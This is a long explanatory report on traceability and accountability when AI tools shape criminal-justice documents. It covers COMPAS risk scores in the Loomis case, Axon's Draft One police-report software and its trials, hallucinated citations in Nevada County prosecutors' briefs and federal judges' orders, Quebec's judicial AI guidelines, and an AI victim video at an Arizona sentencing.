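A defendant who suspects that a score affected the sentence has to argue from a single case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows how difficult this is. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing, and the judge assumed that Loomis had been involved in the shooting.

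The presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nonetheless cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

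Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check how COMPAS had produced them. The court upheld the sentence but turned the report's warning into a rule for judges. It added that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The court also required every presentence report with COMPAS scores to warn judges of four things:

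- The company has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

Loomis could trace part of how his past affected his sentence. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times before, so he could have pointed out a factual mistake. He could not see how much each answer counted. A defendant in Kentucky could work out by hand from the checklist which answer had made the difference between moderate and high risk, but Loomis could not.

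Loomis also couldn't establish how the scores had affected his sentence. When he challenged it, the judge replied that COMPAS had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. This may be true, but Loomis had only the judge's word for it. The judge could not go back and sentence him without having seen the scores, whereas researchers in Utah could estimate a tool's effect because they had thousands of cases without it for comparison.

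The four warnings don't solve this problem, because they concern how reliable the score is, not how the judge used it. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court could then examine that reasoning, although judges may not know how much a score has influenced them. A judge who wrote down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report would leave better evidence, because anyone could compare it with the final sentence.

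## AI-written police reports: field trials and public-records audits

If the AI draft of a police report is kept, anyone could compare it with the report the officer signed. Eric Loomis could make no such comparison, because he had no record of the sentence the judge would have given him without the COMPAS scores. But Axon, which dominates the American market for police body cameras, designed its report-writing tool, Draft One, not to keep the draft. Axon announced the tool in April 2024 and has since changed part of this design.

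### How Draft One produces a report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes these steps:

1. An officer stops the body camera, which uploads its recording to Axon's evidence system. Software transcribes the audio, and about five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
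3. The officer can type or dictate extra details, partly in response to suggestions from the software.
4. A language model turns all this into a narrative, with a placeholder marked "INSERT" wherever the recording lacks something the report needs.
5. The officer fills in the placeholders and corrects the text.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.
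7. The officer pastes the text into the department's records system, or submits it through Axon's own, and a supervisor reviews it.

The model uses the transcript, not the video, so a draft leaves out anything nobody said aloud unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while recording and to repeat what people tell them.

The software writes drafts in the first person by default. This keeps the "I" that language models tend to remove when editing essays, but the software writes it for an officer who hasn't yet read the sentence.

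The default settings also block drafts for felonies and for any incident that ended in an arrest, so they would have blocked a draft about Ray Dolan. But departments can change these settings. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, used Draft One for an arrest narrative that included a felony allegation, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

When a department creates a new type of user account, people with that account can by default read transcripts and generate drafts, but they can't watch the video until an administrator allows it. An officer without video access could check a draft only against the transcript, which may contain mistakes.

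Truleo, a less widely used rival, can write a report from an account the officer leaves by voicemail, as Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) explain in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*. A disclosure on one Arizona trooper's Truleo report attributed all the facts to "the officer's account". Nobody could verify this from the report alone because it did not include the original account, as an Arizona court commissioner complained.

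### What the audit logs left out

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. It found no record of which parts of a signed report the AI had written and which the officer had. Draft One saved neither the model's original text nor the officer's edited versions. The draft was lost once the officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the browser window.

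EFF gives the example of a report containing the sentence "the subject made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and added the sentence, or the model may have guessed from the audio that the subject made one. Without the AI draft, a lawyer could only ask the officer which had happened, and the officer might not remember.

Axon provided audit logs of the actions taken on each report and of each officer's activity in the system. Both recorded when an officer requested a draft and when the officer signed the acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. EFF also found no way to export a list of all the officers who had used Draft One or all the reports they had written with it, so an auditor might have to open hundreds of logs one at a time.

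Police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers Axon promoted most, told EFF that they could not list their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 of its own from about four months. Its staff could search for the words "draft one" because the office required a sentence at the bottom of each report disclosing the use of AI. This search could still miss some reports because, according to Axon's guide, officers can delete an automatic footer before they copy the text.

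Axon had a better list of AI-assisted reports than the police in Frederick, Colorado, who struggled to find theirs when a journalist asked for them. An Axon representative first suggested going through each user's log, then wrote that the company tracked these reports internally and exported the data.

### Axon's reasons for not keeping drafts

During a recorded discussion of the product, someone asked an Axon product manager whether users could later see which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He replied that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

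In criminal cases, prosecutors have to give the defence certain evidence, including evidence that helps the defendant. Each stored draft is another document that somebody has to find, read and perhaps hand over. Hertfordshire's disclosure officer found that this created extra work when the force tried AI-written witness statements. But a draft that differs from the signed report on something important is the most likely to cause problems, and it may also be the one a defendant needs most.

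Another Axon executive compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a typed report. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas an AI-assisted report mixes the officer's text with text from Axon's software. The comparison is fair for the officer's own edits, but it doesn't justify discarding the model's first version, because officers can explain what they meant only by sentences they wrote themselves.

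Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated the month before EFF's investigation, describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports from participating agencies. To help Axon improve Draft One, the model summarises what officers corrected, added or removed. The software strips out personal details, and no Axon employee reads the reports, so the summaries would not help a particular defendant. But the programme shows that Axon could learn from these differences at a time when a court had no way to see them.

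### What has changed since 2025

Axon's current guide describes a feature, scheduled for release in December 2025, that lets departments keep the original draft. Axon says the feature is a response to new laws, including California's SB 524. A department can also now run a report on all its officers' use of Draft One, which removes much of the difficulty EFF described.

| Question | Draft One as EFF examined it in 2025 | Draft One in Axon's May 2026 guide |
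|---|---|---|
| Can the department keep the first draft? | No | Yes, in the United States, if an administrator turns the feature on |
| Does the software save the officer's later edits as separate versions? | No | No |
| Does it save what the officer typed or dictated before the draft? | Not covered by EFF | No, only whether the officer added anything |
| Can the department list its use of the tool? | Only by searching for a disclosure or opening individual logs | Yes |

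The feature is off by default and isn't available outside the United States. Canada's national police force therefore couldn't use it in its year-long trial of Draft One, which began at ten detachments in July 2025, as Nardi (2026) reported in *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio*. If a court partly seals a case and the department redacts a narrative in Axon's records system, the software also completely deletes the saved original drafts unless somebody downloads them first.

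With the feature on, a clerk in Dolan's county could establish that the sentence about the knife was in the first draft, but might not be able to tell whether the model or the officer put it there. If the guard says "his buddy pulled a knife" in the transcript and the draft has Dolan pulling it, the model probably confused the two men. But the officer may have typed "Dolan pulled knife" in the box for extra details. The log would show that the officer added something, but there would be no record of what it was.

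### Safeguards against unread drafts

Axon offers departments several ways to make officers read the reports they sign. An officer can't submit a report that still contains a placeholder. A department can also have the software insert absurd sentences that the officer must remove before submitting. One example in the guide is a sentence about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels.

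Phoenix, which began a 90-day pilot in October 2026, plants an error in every draft. A councilwoman who pushed for the pilot told ABC15 that officers therefore cannot "just check a box" (*Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio*, 2026). That is true, but an officer can spot an out-of-place detail, such as a squirrel, while skimming. An officer can find a false sentence that fits the rest of the report, such as one about a knife, only by remembering the incident accurately or checking the recording.

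Departments can also require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words in a draft. Dolan's officer, who corrected only a street name, would fail to meet even the lowest threshold. But in a 400-word draft, the officer could meet it by changing 40 words, and moving words around and filling in placeholders both count towards the total. A high threshold could even make an accurate draft worse by forcing the officer to change correct sentences.

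According to the guide, an officer can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for a signed acknowledgement. Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

### The trial in Manchester

These safeguards matter little if officers check their drafts carefully, but careful checking takes time, and Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time. Axon's publicity quoted an officer whose department had reportedly cut report-writing time by 82 per cent. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter is a lieutenant.

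Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They used the department's records system to measure the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

The main estimate is very imprecise. Reports by officers with Draft One took about 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the tool could have saved or added a lot of time. Some reports apparently stayed open for a very long time and distorted the averages. When the longest 5 per cent were excluded, officers with Draft One took about 3 minutes longer, from a baseline of 47. The margin of error then runs from roughly 4 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost, which is consistent with a small saving but not with one close to 82 per cent. A further analysis in the same paper compared 6,084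 reports from a whole year, before and after the tool arrived, and also found no significant change.

Axon told Proof News for *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that its figures came from many agencies, and that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That is an average of 22 minutes per report. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported an average of 8 minutes per report with the tool and 23 without it, according to KQED. Such comparisons can mislead if officers use Draft One for simpler incidents, as its default settings encourage. The Manchester trial avoided this problem by assigning officers at random, but it covered one department and an early version of the product.

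Barter thinks that officers saved little time because they had to verify and correct the drafts, and because the software couldn't do the data entry that makes up much of a police report. Anchorage's police department dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because it found that reviewing the drafts cut into the time saved. This may be good for defendants, since it suggests that officers were reading the drafts. But a department that bought the tool to save time has a reason to want less checking.

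About half of the Manchester officers who used Draft One believed it had saved them time, Adams said on RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). Barter said the work feels quicker because there is "a lot less thinking to do". Officers may also be putting less thought into what they sign, but the trial did not measure that.

### Supervisors who could not tell

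A supervisor normally reviews each report an officer submits, and Axon presents this review as a further check on Draft One. To find out how supervisors handle such reports, Adams and other researchers recruited 92 supervisors with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports. The supervisors rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which 20 had been written with Draft One.

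The supervisors were no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports, but they rated those reports lower for accuracy. AI assistance moved a typical report from about the 50th percentile of perceived accuracy to the 36th, according to Adams's summary for the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation. There was no reliable difference in overall quality.

Supervisors considered the AI-assisted reports less accurate. They also tended to rate them as less complete, which makes sense for a tool that works from a transcript. Yet they approved about 22 per cent of the reports in each group and would have sent back the rest.

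The accuracy result calls for some caution because it was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.038), and the researchers looked at several aspects of quality, which makes one such result more likely to occur by chance. All six separate ratings were lower for AI-assisted reports, but they may not be independent, since the same supervisors gave them all and a report that seems vague may lose marks on every one. The accuracy rating also reflects supervisors' impressions rather than a count of false statements, which would require comparing each report with its recording.

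The finding about detection is more reliable, and it matters more for traceability. If experienced supervisors can't recognise AI text, a judge or defence lawyer probably can't either. They will know that software wrote part of a report only if somebody tells them or a log records it.

### Errors in drafts and statements

In Heber City, Utah, a Draft One report described an officer turning into a frog because a body camera had picked up the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog* in the background. Sims explains in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* that the officer caught the error before submitting the report. The police had maintained that the software could report only what was in the audio, which in this case included the film.

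In a more serious example, Australian police tested Draft One on a past case, and the draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman had said there had been "no threats or anything like that". *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes the test, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026.

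In a real case, that sentence could have affected a decision about bail or charges. It is fluent, names who supposedly made the threats, and is plausible enough that a search for absurd statements would miss it. The officer found the mistake by comparing the draft with the footage during a test designed to find mistakes. One example can't establish how often officers would miss such an error on an ordinary shift.

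The closest thing to a systematic check is Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's evaluation of a trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary in England. The force tested a different tool, ADA, which drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The researchers interviewed users, analysed the language of the statements and looked at data on the process. The statements had few spelling or grammatical mistakes, but they contained small omissions and errors, including details the AI had made up, and described incidents without a clear context or narrative.

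A witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, including any swearing. ADA wrote in a mainly academic style and used words that witnesses don't normally use. A lawyer who asks a victim what she meant by a phrase in her statement may therefore be asking about a phrase she never used. Unlike Dolan, who had no chance to correct the police report about him, the victim can correct her statement, because she and the officer must agree on the final version before she signs it.

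ADA helped officers who found writing difficult, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it. Extra quality checks offset some of the productivity gains, and in a summary for the ACLU, Adams put the result at an additional 18.5 minutes per incident. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird studied only the first version of ADA and expected the second to do better.

### What the officer remembers in court

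A trial may take place a year or more after an arrest, and by then the officer may rely mainly on the report. On the RTI International podcast, Adams argued that officers remember an event better if they have written about it than if they have only reviewed someone else's text. He suggested that they start from their own notes or spoken account, have the software organize these, and then edit every sentence. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said the worst outcome would be an officer saying in the witness box, "the AI wrote that, I signed it". Quinn also worried that officers would check less carefully as they got used to the tool, a form of automation bias.

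These are informed opinions, and no published trial seems to have tested how well police officers remember incidents that AI wrote up for them. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for concern. In the experiment, 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it, and some were given a version containing false information. Those who read the false version remembered the original incident less accurately and judged it differently.

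So an officer who misses an error while reviewing a draft might later repeat it in court, believing it to be true. Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage, which largely worked. But the participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was there has a stronger memory to compare with the draft, though they may also have attended many similar incidents that month.

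During a federal case in Chicago about immigration enforcement, it emerged that a federal agent had used ChatGPT to help prepare a report on the use of force. Judge Sara Ellis doubted the agents' credibility and identified differences between the official accounts and the video. An appeals court later vacated her preliminary injunction because the dispute had become moot, and the case set no binding rule about police reports, as Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* points out.

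The differences don't prove that ChatGPT introduced the errors, since people also write inaccurate reports without it. But Ellis doubted the agents themselves, and using the software did not protect them. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warned in a conference talk reported by Police1 that officers who lose their credibility may be unable to testify, which can end their police careers.

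### Charges, pleas and sentences

Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that police reports shape decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. No published study has measured whether AI-written reports change any of these decisions, and no one has published a count of the false statements that remain in reports after officers review and sign them.

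Researchers can't compare the outcomes of cases with and without AI-written reports if the police can't identify which reports used AI, as in Lafayette. Even where police can identify them, a simple comparison could mislead, because Draft One's default settings steer its use towards minor incidents, which would lead to lighter sentences regardless of who wrote the report.

A randomised trial would solve this, but it would have to be much larger than Manchester's. Suppose prosecutors normally bring charges in half of the cases police send them, and AI drafts change that by five percentage points. A trial would then need about 1,600 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and more if the same officers wrote many of the reports. Palm Beach County produced over 3,000 AI-assisted reports in about four months, so a few large departments could manage it.

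Errors would be easier to study. Researchers could compare recordings with drafts, signed reports and reports written without AI to see whether names go missing, and count false statements at the same time. American departments can now keep the first drafts needed for this comparison.

The Phoenix pilot may provide the first figures on outcomes, because the department plans to record how investigators' cases end, along with overtime and response times. But the pilot ends on 31 December 2026, when many serious cases that began during it will still be waiting for trial, and the department's announced measures do not include errors in the reports.

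## Court cases: AI in prosecutors' filings, judges' orders and a sentencing hearing

Nobody has counted the false statements left in signed police reports, but lawyers and judges have caught AI errors in other court documents. Most of these errors involve citations. Lawyers cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page, and a language model can produce a convincing citation to a decision that no court ever made. Lawyers call these invented citations hallucinations.

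For each case, it helps to ask who drafted the document, who signed it, how the fault was discovered, what record existed, who answered for it, and what the affected person got.

### Four criminal cases in Nevada County, California

Between August and November 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, a small county in the Sierra Nevada foothills, filed six briefs with false citations in four criminal cases. The most detailed account is one side's version, because it comes from lawyers for Kyle Kjoller, one of the defendants, who want the court to punish the prosecutors. Santina, White and colleagues (2026), in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, give these dates for the four original briefs:

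| Date filed | What the prosecutor wanted | Who noticed the errors | Days until someone noticed | Further days until the office withdrew or fully corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August | To defeat a motion to exclude evidence | The judge | 20 | 0 |
| 13 August | To stop a defendant getting treatment instead of prosecution | Defence lawyers | 78 | 67 |
| 4 September | To keep Kjoller in jail before trial | Defence lawyers | 13 | 163 |
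| 11 September | To stop another defendant getting treatment | Defence lawyers | 62 | 64 |

The other two were amended versions of the treatment briefs, which were supposed to fix the errors but kept some of them.

Deputy prosecutor Amelia Vogt wrote the first brief, and another deputy, Madison Maxwell, wrote the other five. All six carry the name of the elected district attorney, Jesse Wilson. The brief against Kjoller cited three cases that did not exist. The volume and page numbers it gave for them led to unrelated decisions, including one about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Maxwell had verified this brief under penalty of perjury.

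When Kjoller's lawyers suggested that AI had invented the cases, Maxwell denied using it. She said she had been reading several real cases in different browser tabs and had mixed up their names and numbers. In another of the four cases, she told the judge that she had put quotation marks around text she meant to italicise. Her supervisor, Lydia Stuart, told a defence lawyer that the citations referred to real lower-court decisions. According to Santina and colleagues, Stuart also suggested that raising the possibility of AI without a good basis was unethical. Stuart has since described her side of these exchanges as "inquisitive".

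In February 2026, the office conceded that the citations had "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. It could delay that admission for so long partly because people also mistype names and mix up cases. Readers can tell from a finished brief that a citation is false, but they can rarely prove how it got there.

### What Maxwell could not say

In August 2026 Maxwell argued in a sworn declaration that the court should not punish her. She said she had used generative AI to edit court documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. But she could not "say with certainty" which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting, and which from the brain fog she attributed to diabetes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026).

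So Maxwell, who wrote and signed these briefs, cannot tell which of the mistakes are hers. This is an unusually clear failure of traceability. She could have prevented most of it with little effort by saving each brief before and after the AI edited it, so that anyone could compare the two versions. Her prompt history might still help, if it exists.

Maxwell, who was in her first job after law school, also said in her declaration that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and that junior lawyers often worked with minimal oversight. She said her supervisor would not let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise to the court, the defence lawyers and the defendants.

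The office gave the court a different account, saying that the filings at issue came from two deputies during about four weeks, before it had adopted AI research tools. Stuart declared that the judge in the first case warned her about hallucinations on 28 August, and that the office then immediately told its lawyers not to rely on AI.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a manager can encourage lawyers to try a public chatbot before the office buys its own tool. Maxwell filed the brief against Kjoller on 4 September, one week after the judge's warning on 28 August. Maxwell's ignorance is a poor excuse if the office's warning was as clear as Stuart says, but if staff heard only a vague reminder, more of the responsibility belongs to managers, who by then knew what could go wrong. Thompson judges ignorance by what a person should have foreseen, and the office's leaders could foresee much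 more after the judge's warning than before it.

Courts have been slow to examine these questions. California's Court of Appeal at first refused to consider sanctions. The state Supreme Court sent the matter back in January 2026, and in August the Court of Appeal appointed a judge as a referee to investigate. The Nevada County district attorney's office declined to discuss the substance of the case with CBS News for *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*, but said it had taken corrective measures and looked forward to working with the referee. No findings appear to be public yet.

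The referee may also need to establish how many other briefs contain errors. The office says it reviewed 18 months of its filings and found only minor citation problems outside the four cases. But Santina and colleagues object that the office has not explained how it did the review, how many briefs it checked, or how it decided that AI had not caused the problems.

The Court of Appeal agreed with Kjoller that his detention before trial was unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing. It found that the detention breached California's constitutional rules on bail, which would have been true even if every citation in the prosecutors' brief had been real. The sanctions proceedings concern the prosecutors' conduct and do not by themselves change the outcome of his case.

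In Kenosha County, Wisconsin, a judge also dealt with the prosecutor and the two defendants separately. The judge sanctioned District Attorney Xavier Solis over his undisclosed use of AI in a burglary case, then dismissed the case. A defence lawyer said the only reason for the dismissal was lack of probable cause, not the AI errors, according to CBS News' *Kenosha County, Wisconsin judge sanctions prosecutor over AI use in court filings*.

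### Two federal judges and their staff

A judge's order takes effect even if its reasons are wrong, whereas a prosecutor who cites an invented case can only ask a court to act on it. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law, listed people who were not parties to the case, and mentioned four people who did not appear in it.

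Three days later Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities case about a biopharmaceutical company. The decision contained false quotations and wrongly stated that judges had refused to dismiss earlier lawsuits. In both cases, the losing side had strong reasons to check the ruling and ample resources to do so. Mississippi's attorney general represented the defendants who challenged Wingate's order, and the company's lawyers found the errors in Neals's decision.

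The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version that carried the old date, removed the original from the public docket (the court's official list of documents in a case), and called the mistakes "clerical". The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, asked both judges whether anyone in their chambers had used AI and called on them to put the original orders back on the docket.

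A court can mark a bad order as withdrawn and leave it where people can read it, which addresses the reasonable concern that somebody might find it later and rely on it. The parties already had copies of Wingate's first order, so removing it mainly affected everyone else, including anyone who wanted to compare the two versions and see what a federal judge had signed. A replacement with the old date makes the comparison even harder, because a later reader might not realise there was an earlier version.

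Both judges eventually admitted in letters to Grassley that their staff had used generative AI. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT. Before these letters, the parties knew whose name was on each order but not who had drafted it or with what tools.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also summarises the new staff rules that the judges described. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, and staff must print and attach each cited case. Neals has banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and has added several levels of review. The printing rule should be very effective against invented cases, because staff can't print a decision that doesn't exist. It would not catch a false account of the evidence,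 such as the sentence about Ray Dolan's knife. To catch that, the second reviewer would have to check the draft against the case file.

Lawyers who make similar mistakes usually face a judge who can punish them. A California court fined one lawyer $10,000 in 2025 for a filing with more than 20 invented quotations, and judges in the state have since fined 19 other lawyers and people representing themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times. Federal judges have life tenure, and no client can dismiss them. Grassley's committee could demand a public explanation, which is part of accountability, but it could not fine the judges or decide the cases again.

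The federal courts had no permanent policy on AI at the time. Their administrative office had set up a task force, which issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, just after the two orders. The guidance permits judges and staff to use and experiment with AI. It suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use, but does not require them to. The administrative office describes the guidance as general suggestions to help courts until it develops permanent policies.

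### How common judicial use is

Like Wingate and Neals, many federal judges have had AI in their chambers. In a Northwestern University survey published in 2026, more than 60 per cent of 112 federal judges had used at least one popular AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22 per cent used AI daily or weekly. Wu adds in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that courts and judges don't disclose all such use.

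The survey counts use for any judicial task, so the 60 per cent may include judges who tried a research tool once and never used it in preparing an order. The figure also covers only the judges who responded. Judges strongly interested in AI may have been more willing to take part, while others may have been reluctant to admit that they use it.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, told Wu how he uses AI. Before a hearing, he gives it the parties' filings and gets back a timeline of the case and a list of claims. He may also ask it to find weaknesses in an argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling, but only after he has decided the outcome. Two state judges also described deciding the outcome before having AI draft the ruling.

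Deciding first is a sensible precaution and gives a judge a better claim to be the decision's author, but the earlier tasks can affect the outcome too. In Rodriguez's example of an age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool missed the worst one and the judge relied on its list, the ruling could be wrong even though every sentence in it was true. Rodriguez says that he does his own preparation and treats AI as "an extra set of eyes", which should reduce this risk, but someone who loses the case has no way to check.

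### An invented precedent in Quebec

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited invented cases. Four levels of the province's courts, from municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, responded with joint guidelines. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee describes the guidelines in detail in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026).

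The Quebec guidelines are much stricter than the American interim guidance. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess whether a witness is credible, reason about the law, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. Rodriguez's method of deciding first and then having AI write the ruling would therefore break the guidelines.

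Under the guidelines, a judge also can't attribute an error to the tool, so the judge must answer for it. But this doesn't help anyone discover the error, because judges have no duty to disclose that they used AI. As Lee points out, lawyers must find errors by checking the citations themselves.

The distinction between rephrasing and drafting may also be hard to enforce. Suppose a judge writes three rough notes and the software turns them into two pages of reasons. The judge may call this rephrasing, while a losing party might call it drafting. An appeal court could settle the question if it had the notes, but courts don't normally publish a judge's notes.

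Canadian law already has a test for judges who copy their reasons from someone else. In *Cojocaru*, a case about a British Columbia hospital, the trial judge had copied large parts of one side's written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. The party challenging it must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues independently.

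Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test, but the losing party would probably struggle to prove the copying. The parties in *Cojocaru* could prove it because the original argument was in the court file, where anyone could compare it with the judgment. When a judge copies from a chatbot, the parties usually have no original to find. The law presumes judges have done their job, and fluent reasons with correct citations give a party very little evidence to challenge that presumption.

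### An AI video at an Arizona sentencing

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said a risk score had made no difference to the sentence, so Loomis could not prove that it had. Gabriel Horcasitas had better evidence that AI had influenced his sentence, because his judge praised an AI video in open court.

Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation near Phoenix in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, after nine of Pelkey's relatives and friends had spoken, his sister Stacey Wales played a video that used AI to recreate his face and voice. Speaking words Wales had written, the AI version of Pelkey introduced itself as AI, addressed Horcasitas and spoke of forgiveness.

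Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI" and that the forgiveness in it seemed genuine. He then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Courts can consider more kinds of information at sentencing than at trial, but it must still be reasonably reliable. Earlier Arizona law allowed families to show real photographs and footage, and the judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in this video. They objected to the AI figure, which presented what Wales imagined her brother would say as if he were saying it. The figure also claimed to be a true representation of him, a problem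 the judges thought no disclaimer could fix.

The state had argued that the video reflected Pelkey's character and matched a statement he had written himself, which his brother read at the hearing. Prosecutors and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, as Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, told the court that the video didn't disclose who had written the words, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Under the court's reasoning, a clearer credit would probably not have made the video admissible, since viewers would still have seen Pelkey speaking.

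The appeal court said that the record did not show precisely how the video changed the sentence, but that there was "no question it played a role". It is not obvious whether the video made the sentence harsher or more lenient. A message of forgiveness might make a judge more lenient, and Lang remarked that he hadn't heard the figure in the video ask for the maximum. But seeing a dead man speak could also make his death seem worse.

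The comparison with the prosecutors' request is also incomplete because it leaves out the term of more than two years that Horcasitas received for endangering someone else with a stray shot. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two terms one after the other, but Lang let him serve them together. Horcasitas would therefore spend less time in prison overall than the state had asked for, as his trial lawyer told Law360 in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. The appeal court found that relying on something as unreliable as the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair, so it did not need to decide whether he would have received a shorter sentence without it.

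Because his lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing, Horcasitas had to meet the demanding standard of fundamental error, and he succeeded. It helped that everyone in the courtroom had seen the video, the figure in it had said it was AI, and the transcript included Lang's reaction. Even so, both sides asked in August 2025 to pause the appeal while the trial court settled what the official record contained, and the pause lasted until November, according to the docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026).

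He has not yet been resentenced, because prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, as KJZZ reported in *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). If he gets a new hearing, Wales is prepared to read the same words herself. The new judge could then hear every sentence from the video and this time lawfully impose the same 10.5 years.

The Arizona decision may also discourage judges from disclosing how such videos affect them. If Lang had watched the video without commenting on it and imposed the same sentence with a conventional explanation, Horcasitas would have had much less evidence for his appeal.

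In another recent Arizona case, the one involving a state trooper's report written with Truleo, the court commissioner released a drink-driving suspect because the report disclosed that AI had helped write it but not how much. He had not identified any false statement in the report, and prosecutors later charged the suspect anyway, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. Without the disclosure, the same report would probably have raised no questions. Arizona's Supreme Court has declined to ban judges from using AI and has asked a committee for clear standards, with a status report due by 1 March 2027.

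### Why invented citations dominate the known cases

Researchers and journalists can study only the cases that somebody detects. An invented citation is about the easiest AI error to detect, because a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether the case exists. Slanted reasoning is much harder to identify. An order may emphasise one witness and barely mention another, and a reader can't tell whether the judge weighed them that way or accepted the emphasis of an AI draft.

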